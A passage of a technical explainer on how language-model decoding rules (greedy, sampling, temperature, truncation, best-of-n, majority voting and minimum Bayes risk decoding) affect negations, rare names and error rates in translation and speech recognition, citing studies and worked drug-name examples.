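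Most of the translations from Chinese that appeared to lose the negation were correct. In a separate set of 600 translations, 100 from each model, the automatic check flagged 49 as having lost the negation. It searched only for words such as "not", but 44 of the 49 expressed the negation with other words, such as "unclear", "unwilling" or "dissatisfied". That leaves five possible errors, or 0.8% of the 600.

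The models also did well on 216 longer sentences adapted from a standard translation test set. A language model had reversed the main statement of each sentence, for example by changing a report that Schneider testified by video link from an air force base to say that he did not. Another language model judged the translations. All six models preserved whether the main statement was positive or negative in at least 97% of translations from English and 93% of translations into English.

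Some of these negated sentences are rather unlikely, since few reports would specify the base from which someone did not testify. The models usually kept the negation anyway. But real documents would be harder for them, because the researchers had discarded sentences whose negation was ambiguous or hard to express in any of the four languages, and had left out words like "never" and "nothing".

All these translations came from greedy decoding, so in the correct ones the model had given the negation enough probability for even the simplest decoding rule to keep it. The study doesn't include probabilities for the few errors, so either the model or the decoding rule could have caused them.

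### Finding and reversing the negation signal

Nguyen and colleagues also found where the models represent negation. At each layer of the network, a model represents a token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. The researchers took 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in the negation, subtracted the numbers for the positive sentence from those for the negative one, and averaged the results:

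d = average of (h_negative − h_positive)

While the model translated a new sentence, they added a multiple of d to the numbers for each source token:

h′ = h + α × d

A positive α should insert a negation into the translation, and a negative α should remove one. A change counted as a success only if the output stayed in the right language and kept the rest of the content. Depending on the model and language, insertion worked in 60% to 99% of cases and removal in 74.5% to 100%. Adding random numbers of the same overall size never inserted a negation in a typical run, but it removed one in up to 8% of cases.

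The signal is largely the same in different languages. The d computed from English sentences inserted negations with 48% to 100% success across the four languages and removed them with 77% to 99%. It also represents negation expressed without the word "not". The models had translated 44 Chinese sentences with words such as "unclear", and subtracting d reversed the meaning of 30 of them. For example, "This projector is unclear" became "This projector is clear".

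### Questions that contain a "not"

A model can represent a negation clearly and still give the wrong answer to a question that contains one. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Almost any city other than Madrid would be a correct answer to the second. The questions came from six existing collections on facts, reasoning and images. When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases.

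Four of the open models were also in the translation study, so their results can be compared directly.

| Model | Negations kept in 100 short English sentences | Original answer repeated under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100 | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 39.7% |

Language models can now usually copy a negation from a source, but they don't reliably act on one that goes against a strong expectation. The commercial models, OpenAI's Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet, did no better than the best open model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which repeated its answer in 37.4% of cases.

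The six collections contain strange questions about things like capitals, occupations, relatives and colours. Someone who heard "What isn't the capital of Spain?" might assume a slip of the tongue and say "Madrid", and some of the models' repetitions may reflect a similar reading. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but deliberately did not require them to sound natural. Models may do better on a much more natural question, such as which painkillers a patient on warfarin should not take.

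Repetition does seem to depend partly on how probable the answer was to begin with. The more probability a model gave its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer under negation, although the strength of this relationship varied between models. Models also tended to give one answer most often to negated questions of a given type, such as Paris for cities. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and question collection, repetition was more common when that answer was the one to avoid.

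The expectation does not have to come from well-known facts. One collection asks about invented people, so models have to find the answers in documents supplied with the questions. Luna still repeated its answer in 68% of cases in this collection, and Sonnet did so in 65%.

### Why the original answer wins

A model can be so confident in an answer that a negation doesn't change its top choice, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose the model scores "Madrid" 6 points above "Paris" before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Madrid is then e⁶, or about 400, times as probable. If adding "not" reduces the lead by 4 points, Madrid is still 2 points ahead and about seven times as probable. If the lead had been 3 points, the same reduction would have put Paris ahead.

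Yoon and colleagues found a mechanism of this kind in Gemma 3 12B. Attention heads are parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. When the question contains a "not", some heads take less information from "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Other heads strengthen the general idea of a city, and certain neurons promote a particular city, such as Paris. These neurons tend to promote the same candidates whatever the original answer was, so the model can promote the answer it should avoid.

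The same changes occurred in failed cases, but they were weaker. One head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated its answer. Doubling the changes in 256 selected neurons altered about 41% of the repeated answers. The explanation for the effect of confidence is less certain, because the heads that retrieve the original answer did not support it any more strongly in the failed cases than in the successful ones.

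*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes errors with negation more to a competing process. The study gave six models of about seven billion parameters, none trained to follow instructions, prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the scores of one right word and one wrong word, here "dog" and "frog". The right word scored higher for only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, compared with 92% to 97% of the prompts without negation.

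Yet in 95% to 98% of the pairs, the negation moved the scores towards the right word. In the Madrid example, the wrong word's lead shrinks from 6 points to 2 but does not disappear. According to Zhou and colleagues, the middle layers build a usable representation of "not an amphibian", and attention in later layers then overrides it with a simple association between "amphibian" and "frog".

To test this, they restricted attention in the later layers to the first token and the current one, so those layers could no longer bring in information from "amphibian". Accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts on which they measured accuracy. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so the shortcut is at most part of the problem.

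### Is the model or the decoding rule at fault?

The late-layer shortcut is a fault in the model because it changes the scores before any decoding rule uses them. But a repeated answer could still be a decision error, because a negated question has many correct answers and the probability may be split among them, as with the six warnings on the warfarin label. Greedy decoding could then return "Madrid" even if the other cities together were more probable.

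Yoon and colleagues used greedy decoding for the open models and didn't report the total probability of the correct alternatives. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy improved greatly when they compared the average scores of several right and several wrong words. An average score is not a total probability, but the result suggests that comparing single words makes the models look worse than they are. Drawing 100 ancestral samples for each question and counting the answers other than "Madrid" would estimate the total probability of the correct alternatives.

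### Training a stronger response to "not"

Yoon and colleagues changed the model and left the decoding rule alone. Their method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), exaggerates the effect that a negation already has. For each pair of questions, it takes the original model's scores for the first token of the answer and computes a target:

target = plain scores + β × (negated scores − plain scores)

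With β = 1, the target is the model's current response to the negated question. ALiT chooses the smallest β, up to a limit of 20, that puts another token ahead of the original answer by as much as the original answer led before the negation. In the Madrid example, the negation shifts the difference by 4 points and the original lead is 6, so the target needs a shift of 12 and β is 3. If the original lead were 3, β would be 1.5. Training then moves the model's probabilities for the negated question towards the target, while a second term penalises any change in its answers to plain questions.

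The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on one collection of factual questions and tested it on the other five. They compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains on examples of alternative answers, unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer, and direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of an alternative relative to the original.

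| Training method | Answer changed | Changed answer was of the right type | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 97% | 80% |
| ALiT | 85% | 98% | 76% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87% | 99% | 39% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89% | 58% | 84% |
| DPO | 99% | 53% | 84% |

Variety here is the share of answers that differ from the most common one. DPO almost always changed the answer, but nearly half the time the new answer was the wrong kind, such as something other than a city. Supervised fine-tuning gave the right kind of answer but relied on a few common ones. When the most common answer was the one to avoid, the model gave it even more often than before training. ALiT reduced repetition in those cases too. It hardly affected accuracy on plain questions, and the average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

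## Drawing samples instead of taking the maximum

People who can't retrain a model to respond better to "not" can still change the decoding rule. The simplest alternative to MAP decoding is ancestral sampling.

In the earlier example of two drug names with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, MAP decoding never writes the rare name, while sampling writes it about as often as doctors say it. A health authority that wanted to know how much of each drug doctors prescribe would therefore get roughly the right answer from sampled transcripts and a badly wrong one from MAP decoding. (Adding up the probabilities would be better still, since it avoids the random error.)

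However, each patient gets a random draw, which is right only 58% of the time, compared with 70% for the most probable output. Running the software twice on the same recording can produce two different prescriptions.

### Temperature

Most products that sample first alter the probabilities with a setting called temperature, T. The software divides every token's score by T before the softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

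p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / (sum of p(u)^(1/T) over all tokens u)

At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09. After rescaling they are about 0.845 and 0.155.

| Temperature | Common name | Rare name | Recordings with the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.155 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.604 | 0.396 | 54% |

Lowering the temperature makes the transcripts more accurate, but the rare drug's name appears less often, until sampling becomes greedy decoding. Rarer items lose a larger share of their probability. For example, if one name has a probability of 0.05 and a single other name has the rest, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the first name's probability to 0.003.

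La Rosa (2026) reports in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that default temperatures mostly lie between 0.6 and 1.0. Of thirteen open models tested on difficult multiple-choice questions, six lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. They lost accuracy because their text ran on until it hit the length limit or ended without an answer, not because they chose wrong answers more often.

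### Truncation

Such breakdowns come from the many tokens that are individually very unlikely. Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (*Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, 2023) show the probabilities for one word of an English–German translation. All but five of the 32,000 tokens had a probability below 0.02, but together they held 21.4% of the total probability, so ancestral sampling would pick one of them about once in five draws. Truncation sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero and rescales the rest. The three common versions differ in how they set the cutoff.

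Suppose the five most probable tokens at some step have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.015, and the fifth begins a rare drug name. All other tokens share the remaining 0.015.

| Rule | What it keeps | The rare name |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, with k = 10 | The 10 most probable tokens | Stays |
| Top-p, with p = 0.9 | The fewest top tokens that together hold at least 0.9 (here three, with 0.93) | Removed |
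| Epsilon, with ε = 0.02 | Every token with a probability of at least 0.02 | Removed |

Without truncation, about 15 samples in 1,000 would start with this name, but with a threshold of 0.02 none would, however many were drawn. The threshold applies to each token rather than to the whole name, so a name made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 each survives, although its total probability is only 0.01.

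In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often truncation would have removed the next token in human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles. Averaged over five open models, top-k with k = 10 removed 18.8% of the writers' tokens, and top-p with p = 0.9 removed 8.8%. Epsilon sampling with a threshold of 0.0003 removed 4.2%.

The losses fell mainly on words that carry content. In a separate test with three small GPT-2 models from 2019, top-k with k = 10 removed 47.7% of the tokens in numerals and 35.4% of those in proper nouns, compared with 12.0% for function words such as "the" and "of". These models were continuing a text, with no source to determine which number came next. A translation or speech recognition system works from a source, so it should give the right number a much higher probability and lose it less often.

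La Rosa tested truncation on six models that kept their accuracy at higher temperatures, and no version of it reliably improved their accuracy at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, although each test had only 50 questions, too few to rule out a gain of up to 9 points. Truncation is useful mainly at higher temperatures, which few products use. At 1.3, it recovered most of the accuracy that the fragile models had lost.

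### One sample and the best of thirty

Ancestral samples preserve rare words on average, but a single sample is usually a poor translation. If unsuitable tokens held 2% of the probability at every step, a 30-token sentence would have a 45% chance of containing at least one. Eikema and Aziz measured the difference with METEOR, a score out of 100 for how well a translation's words match those of a human translation. They also measured the quality of the best sample with an oracle, which uses the human translation to pick the closest of 30 samples.

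| | Beam search | One sample | Oracle, 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All languages, text like the training data | 29.4 | 25.9 | 34.8 |
| All languages, test sets | 28.6 | 22.4 | 32.0 |
| German, test set | 37.1 | 23.6 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala, test sets | 24.3 | 21.8 | 28.9 |

For translation into Sinhala, a random sample was as good as beam search on the test set, but for German it was 14.4 points worse. The oracle, which uses the correct translation to pick the best sample, overtook beam search with 5 to 10 samples in most cases and with 15 to 25 on the German test set. A product can't use an oracle because it doesn't have the correct translation, but the result shows that the samples often include better translations and that the difficulty is picking them out. METEOR scores the whole sentence, so these scores don't show whether the better samples also kept more names and numbers.

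Sampling can also turn up more accurate transcripts than greedy decoding in speech recognition. In *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026), the best of 16 sampled transcripts had a word error rate 26.2% lower than greedy decoding on a set of difficult audiobook recordings. When the researchers halved the scores before sampling, which works like a temperature of 2, the gain shrank to 2.6%. The transcripts varied much more, but mostly at words that greedy decoding already had right.

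### Best-of-n

A practical system can replace the oracle with a scorer. It draws n samples, the scorer rates each one, and the system returns the one with the highest rating. This is best-of-n. It can recover a drug name only if at least one sample contains it, which for a name with probability p happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

Ten samples include the rare drug, which has a probability of 0.3, at least once 97% of the time. They include a name with a probability of 0.015 only 14% of the time, and even 100 samples miss it 22% of the time.

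The scorer must then identify the right answer, which is hard when the fact is obscure. *Inside-Out* tested three open models on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a particular book or manufactured a particular vehicle, with 1,000 samples per question. The scorer was a small classifier that used the model's internal representation of each answer to estimate whether the answer was correct.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
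|---|---|
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| Most probable sample | 22.3% |
| Sample with the best score from the classifier | 23.7% |
| Oracle | 44.3% |

For more than half of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. For almost half of the rest, the classifier chose a wrong answer even though the samples included a correct one. It succeeded on the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012, but the classifier rated "Volvo" highest of all the sampled answers.

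In speech transcription, a list of likely names can also help in choosing among samples. Kumar and Sachdeva had Whisper transcribe each recording five times at temperatures from 0 to 0.8. OpenAI's GPT-4o then used a list to correct names and specialist terms, working from either one transcript or all five. The table gives the error rate on the listed names and terms.

| | Medical | Company earnings calls | Air traffic control | General speech |
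|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.6% | 15.9% | 42.0% | 17.9% |
| Corrected from one transcript | 12.1% | 9.6% | 37.4% | 12.4% |
| Five transcripts, merged by voting | 12.6% | 9.6% | 36.9% | 11.2% |
| Five transcripts, GPT-4o picks one | 11.9% | 9.8% | 34.6% | 9.2% |

For medical terms, most of the improvement came from the list and the correction, while four extra transcripts added almost nothing. The extra transcripts helped more with noisy radio traffic and general speech. One likely reason is that Whisper gave many of the missed medical terms too little probability to appear in five attempts.

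A method that only selects from candidate transcripts can do no better than the best candidate. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that a corrector can do better, because it can write words that appear in none of the candidates. This also means it can add words that nobody said.

### Majority voting

If no scorer is available, the system can take a vote by grouping the samples by their final answer and returning the most frequent one. For the warfarin label, where six differently worded warnings have a combined probability of 0.84, a vote on whether the patient may take the medicine would produce a clear majority for "no". Voting therefore works even when an answer's probability is split among paraphrases, as long as there is a way to recognise which outputs mean the same thing.

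Voting among samples does not help an item that ranks second in probability. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that the chance of a correct answer getting more votes than a more probable wrong one falls to zero as the number of samples grows. In the example of the two drugs, this happens quickly.

| Samples per recording | Rare name written, per 1,000 recordings | Recordings with the right name |
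|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 58% |
| 5 | 163 | 63% |
| 11 | 78 | 67% |
| 21 | 26 | 69% |

More votes bring the accuracy closer to the mode's 70% and remove the rare drug again. A similar effect may explain why Kumar and Sachdeva found slightly more errors on medical terms when they merged five medical transcripts by voting on each word than when they used one.

Voting suits questions that a model usually gets right. On hard questions, it can turn an answer that was occasionally right into one that is never right. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting hurt two families of small models on 56.6% and 65.7% of 198 difficult science questions. Voting also helps less when there are many possible answers, because the votes scatter. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) reports that a vote of 20 on 1,500 clinical cases, with over 100 possible diseases, was only 1.8 percentage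 points more accurate than the best single model.

The right answer sometimes loses a majority vote. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three AI agents debated 1,754 questions and split two to one on 686 of them. The lone dissenter was right in 175 of those splits, or 25.5%. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 competition maths questions to three open models and took 16 samples for each. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, while at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples in 43% of cases. Those cases resemble decision errors. The other 57% aren't necessarily model errors, since 16 samples can easily miss an answer that the model gives 10% of the time.

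Ma and Zhang also tested when to overrule the vote. Eight more attempts by the same model rarely agreed on a different answer. Having the model write eight programs and running them worked better. Replacing the vote only when at least six programs agreed corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Lowering the threshold to five corrected 2.8 and introduced 0.7. A more accurate second model corrected up to 9 errors per 100 cases, but the combination was no better than the second model alone.

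### Disagreement as a warning

Samples can also show that an output needs checking, even if the system still returns the mode. If the system draws ten samples for each recording in the two-drug example, they will disagree 97% of the time, so it could flag nearly all of these recordings for a person to check. Disagreement warns of decision errors like these, but it misses the worst model errors. If a model error has reduced the probability of the correct name to 0.001 and a wrong name has the rest, all ten samples will agree on the wrong name 99% of the time.

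It is best to compare the samples by meaning and draw them from the unaltered probabilities, as in the earlier test for telling decision errors from model errors. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the chance that all ten samples of a two-drug recording agree from 3% to 19%. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, found a related distortion from truncation, in which average scores were biased when computed from top-p samples but not from ancestral samples.

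Measured results are modest. On the science questions in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, agreement between samples did not track correctness, and using it to decide when to vote changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) tested entropy, which measures the spread of the next-token probabilities without drawing samples. They looked for errors that clearer audio would fix in four collections of recordings of meetings and dinner parties, made with distant microphones. With the threshold set so that 70% of the flagged tokens were real errors, entropy found only 4% to 18.5% of the errors, depending on the collection. A detector trained on features of the sound and the text found 32.5% to 49.4% in three of the collections and 10% in the fourth, where entropy found 11%.

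Their system then quotes two words and asks the speaker to repeat what they said between them, and a language model revises only that stretch of the transcript. This reduced the word error rate by up to 24%. Repetition supplies new evidence, so it can help even when the model first gave the correct word a low probability. Parashar and colleagues note that it doesn't resolve words that sound the same, and it may do little for drug names that sound nearly alike.

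Another option is to show the user an uncertain reading and ask for confirmation, as Abdullah and Mamun's prescription app does. In one test session, the researcher using the app rejected 18 of its 28 suggestions, but accepted "Relaxo" (dantrolene, a muscle relaxant) for a line that read "Rolac" (ketorolac, a painkiller). The app then gave a false warning about an interaction with dantrolene. Abdullah and Mamun caution that seeing a suggested name may make the user more likely to accept it.

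## Minimum Bayes risk decoding and what it gains

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding compares each candidate with many samples from the model and returns the candidate that is most similar to them on average. Because it uses degrees of similarity, it doesn't have to determine which samples count as the same answer, as majority voting does. Determining this is easy for a multiple-choice question but hard for a translation, where 1,000 samples may all be worded differently.

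### The rule and the algorithm

Let the utility u(h, y) say how good the output h is if y is the correct text. MBR decoding returns the candidate h with the highest value of

(1/N) × sum of u(h, y) over N samples y

The name comes from describing the same choice in terms of losses. Bayes risk is the average loss, and the candidate with the highest average utility is also the one with the lowest average loss. In its usual form, the algorithm has four steps:

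1. Draw N outputs from the model by ancestral sampling.
2. Take these outputs as the candidates.
3. Compute the utility of each candidate against every sample, as if that sample were the correct text, and average the results.
4. Return the candidate with the highest average.

The method uses the samples in place of the correct text, so it needs no human translation or transcript. It doesn't need the candidates' probabilities either, because likely texts are sampled more often and so carry more weight.

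In the warfarin label example, the model gave "Take this with warfarin" a probability of 0.16 and each of six warnings 0.14. Suppose the utility is 1 for identical outputs, 0.8 for different outputs that agree on whether the patient may take the medicine, and 0.5 for outputs that disagree. Using the exact probabilities instead of samples gives these average utilities:

| Candidate | Identical output | Others that agree | Outputs that disagree | Average utility |
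|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take this with warfarin | 0.16 × 1 | none | 0.84 × 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Any one of the six warnings | 0.14 × 1 | 0.70 × 0.8 | 0.16 × 0.5 | 0.78 |

Each warning earns utility from its similarity to the others, so MBR decoding keeps the negation that MAP decoding lost. If the six warnings split the remaining probability equally, the instruction becomes the mode when its probability exceeds one in seven. MBR decoding with this utility would choose the instruction only if its probability exceeded 0.4.

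A real system has only samples, and an unlucky set can still give the wrong result. With ten samples, the system outputs the instruction if it appears at least five times, which happens about 1.3% of the time. A single ancestral sample would be the instruction 16% of the time.

MAP decoding is the special case in which the utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Replacing 0.8 and 0.5 in the table with 0 gives the instruction an expected utility of 0.16 and each warning 0.14, so decoding again selects the instruction. Majority voting is another special case, in which the utility is 1 whenever two outputs have the same final answer.

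The averaging also makes empty translations unlikely to be chosen. Eikema and Aziz describe a sentence for which all 1,000 samples are different and one is empty. Counting can't separate the empty sample from the other 999, since each occurs once. But the empty sample has almost nothing in common with the rest, so its average is very low under most utilities.

### From speech recognition to neural translation

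The principle of choosing the option with the highest expected utility comes from statistical decision theory. Vaibhava Goel and William Byrne applied it to speech recognition in 2000. According to *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, their recogniser first produced a lattice, a compact graph of alternative transcripts with their probabilities, and then chose the transcript with the lowest expected word error rate (WER) instead of the most probable one. This consistently improved results on Switchboard, a standard collection of telephone conversations. Goel, Kumar and Byrne later made such recognisers simpler to build by cutting the lattice into segments (*Segmental Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition*, 2004).

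Kumar and Byrne's *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (2004) applied the rule to translation. Their system listed the 1,000 most probable English translations of each Chinese news sentence and rescaled the probabilities so that they summed to one. It then picked the translation that was closest on average to the others. Kumar and Byrne called this a "consensus translation".

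They also showed how the choice of utility can reflect what a user cares about. Two translations of a sentence about exports differed mainly in one phrase, which was "Guangdong exported high-tech products" in one and "Guangdong's high-tech products", with no verb, in the other. Measures that compare only words gave both the same scores, including a word error rate of 70.6%. A measure that compared their grammatical structure with that of a human translation gave error rates of 65.4% for the version with the verb and 92.3% for the one without.

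Early neural translation systems that used MBR decoding still relied on lists of the most probable outputs. In 2020, Eikema and Aziz used ancestral samples instead, because averages over a beam search list reflect only the most probable texts, not the whole distribution. They drew 30 samples per sentence and used METEOR, the measure of word matches described earlier, as the utility. The table shows METEOR scores on their test sets.

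| Direction | Beam search | MBR decoding |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 34.9 | 31.5 |
| German to English | 39.4 | 37.3 |
| English to Nepali | 31.3 | 34.9 |
| Nepali to English | 17.2 | 16.6 |
| English to Sinhala | 30.3 | 34.8 |
| Sinhala to English | 18.4 | 17.7 |

On average, MBR decoding gained 1.7 points for Nepali and Sinhala, which have little training data, and lost 2.7 for German. The gain came entirely from translating into Nepali and Sinhala, while translations out of them got slightly worse. On text like the training data, however, MBR decoding was ahead in both directions for both languages.

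Two details of the experiment make these gains less impressive. MBR decoding chose its outputs using METEOR, so evaluating them with METEOR favors it. Beam search also did better with models trained with label smoothing, averaging 29.7 over all the test sets, compared with 28.8 for MBR decoding on models trained without it. The results were promising for translation at that time but did not establish a general improvement.

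Müller and Sennrich found a clearer advantage for MBR decoding when the training data was flawed. When about 10% of the training pairs were copies of the source sentence, roughly half of the beam search outputs were copies, compared with fewer than 10% of the MBR outputs. MBR decoding also produced fewer hallucinations (translations unrelated to the source) on unfamiliar subjects. A copy or a hallucination differs from most of the other samples, so its average score is low. On text like the training data, MBR decoding approached the quality of beam search as the number of samples grew, but did not exceed it.

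### Results in speech recognition

Modern speech recognisers still mostly use greedy decoding or beam search. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks* (Jinnai, 2025) compared these with MBR decoding, mainly on versions of Whisper. Jinnai drew the candidates by epsilon sampling with a threshold of 0.01 and used BLEU, which measures shared words and short phrases, as the utility. Jinnai did not use WER as the utility because MBR decoding inflates whichever score it optimises.

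The table shows WERs on 2,620 clear recordings of audiobooks. A beam width of 1 is greedy decoding.

| Recogniser | Beam 1 | Beam 5 | Beam 20 | MBR, 4 samples | MBR, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 6.7% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Whisper medium | 8.7% | 7.8% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 3.6% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Distil-Whisper | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
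| S2T small | 4.5% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| SeamlessM4T | 3.5% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 4.0% | 3.7% |

With the Whisper models, four samples were enough to beat beam search at every width. Increasing the number of samples from eight to 64 made little difference, and the large model's error rate fell from 3.0% to 2.9%. The other two recognisers did worse with eight samples than with beam search at its best width.

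MBR decoding had almost no effect on Wav2Vec 2.0, a different type of speech recogniser that outputs probabilities for each short slice of audio. Its probabilities are so concentrated that random sampling gives the same transcript as greedy decoding, and raising the temperature enough to make the samples differ ruins the transcripts.

Jinnai also added background noise to 1,000 of the audiobook recordings and transcribed them with Whisper large-v3, using 64 samples for MBR decoding.

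| Loudness of speech relative to noise | Greedy | Beam 20 | MBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB (speech much louder) | 4.5% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| 10 dB | 4.9% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| 0 dB (equally loud) | 8.1% | 8.2% | 5.7% |
| −10 dB | 29.0% | 28.4% | 23.5% |
| −20 dB (noise much louder) | 59.0% | 59.0% | 53.0% |

MBR decoding made fewer errors than greedy decoding at every noise level. It removed about 30% of greedy decoding's errors when speech and noise were equally loud, but only 10% at the noisiest level, since even the best sample can contain only what the model could make out.

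MBR decoding also lowered the WER on European Parliament recordings with added noise, from 11.7% to 9.8%. In seven other languages, from Arabic to Vietnamese, error rates fell by 1.2 to 4.6 percentage points. Gains on three sets of noisy Japanese recordings were smaller, between 0.5 and 1.4 points. MBR decoding also improved speech translation between English and Japanese.

### The failure on short utterances

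The exception was a set of recorded meetings, again with added noise, where the WER rose from 38.0% to 56.8%. Many of the utterances are very short, such as "yeah" or "hmm", and the increase was concentrated in those with fewer than six words.

Jinnai attributes this to BLEU. In the basic form that Kumar and Byrne define, BLEU combines matches of one to four consecutive words and is zero if any of these lengths has no match. Two three-word transcripts can't share a run of four words, so every comparison gives about the same score and the choice between candidates becomes arbitrary. A utility based on single words or characters should avoid this, but Jinnai tested other utilities only on the audiobooks, where they gave almost the same WER as BLEU, between 3.3% and 3.5%.

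This failure matters for critical items because the whole answer to a doctor's question may be "no" or "just one". For such answers, majority voting or even greedy decoding would be safer than MBR decoding with BLEU.

### An unexplained result and the best available sample

On the parliamentary recordings, the meetings and the seven other languages, beam search had the same error rate at widths of 1, 5 and 20. After checking the logs, Jinnai explains that Whisper is so confident that greedy decoding already finds the best path. The paper also reports identical error rates for the audiobooks, but its figures for those differ between widths, as the first table above shows.

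The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the gains from MBR decoding. If sampled transcripts vary enough for MBR decoding to remove a sixth of the errors on the parliamentary recordings, a beam of 20 should change at least a few transcripts. Whatever the reason, the comparison on those recordings is effectively between MBR and greedy decoding.

An oracle that used the correct transcript to pick the best of the 64 samples shows how much MBR decoding still misses.

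| Method | English audiobooks | Japanese recordings with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4.2% | 30.5% |
| Reranking by a text-only quality model | 7.3% | 36.8% |
| Reranking by recogniser and language model | 4.3% | 35.8% |
| MBR decoding | 3.3% | 29.1% |
| Oracle | 1.3% | 14.9% |

MBR decoding closed about a third of the gap in word error rate (WER) between greedy decoding and the oracle in English, and about a tenth of the gap in character error rate in Japanese. The average utility is therefore only a rough guide to accuracy. Among the 64 samples for a recording, its correlation with WER averaged −0.39 (−1 would mean a perfect ranking).

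Still, it beat both rerankers, neither of which improved on greedy decoding. The text-only model did not receive the audio. The lack of audio also caused language models to introduce errors into correct transcripts in the correction experiments described earlier.

Jinnai did not count errors on names, numbers or negations separately, so the lower WERs don't show whether MBR decoding kept more of them.

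### Cost and the number of samples

Jinnai gives the cost of MBR decoding as

O(UN² + GN)

where G is the cost of generating one sample and U the cost of one comparison. With 64 samples, the system generates 64 outputs and makes 4,096 comparisons. Beam search with a width of B costs O(GB) and needs no comparisons.

In Jinnai's unoptimised program, greedy decoding took 0.88 seconds per audiobook recording. MBR decoding took 2.5 seconds with four samples and 30 seconds with 64, mostly because it computed BLEU on an ordinary processor. With four samples, the WER was 3.5%, close to the 3.3% with 64.

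More samples help by making the averages more reliable. If a candidate's utilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average has a standard error of 0.2/√N, which is 0.05 with 16 samples and 0.025 with 64. Jinnai cites a proof that, under mild assumptions, the expected utility of the chosen output improves with N at a rate of O(1/√N), so halving the remaining shortfall takes about four times as many samples. Beam search has no useful guarantee like this. But the guarantee applies only to utility averaged over the model's own distribution. If the model tends to produce sentences that are too short, MBR decoding will choose a typical short sentence.

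In their second study of MBR decoding, Eikema and Aziz raised the number of samples from 30 to 405 and found that translations kept improving. MBR decoding therefore has no equivalent of the beam search curse.

They also reduced the computation by using fewer samples for the averages than for the candidates. Comparing 1,005 candidates with 100 samples gave better translations than comparing 405 candidates with 405 samples, and took 100,500 comparisons instead of 164,025. Another version ranks all the candidates with a fast utility, then applies the slower one only to the best of them.

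The candidates and the samples used to score them don't have to come from the same source either. Beam search or truncated sampling can supply good candidates, as long as the averages come from ancestral samples. This could matter for a rare name that truncation removes. No candidate could include the name, but samples containing it would still count in the averages.

With large language models, generating the samples often takes more computation than comparing them, so it helps to generate fewer samples. One approach starts with a few samples and keeps doubling the number until the same output wins twice in a row. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method called QUIT, which generates eight translations at a time and records the highest average utility after each batch. In the main setting, it checks these values after every eight batches and stops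 if they have varied by no more than 0.001. Otherwise it continues, up to a limit of 512 translations.

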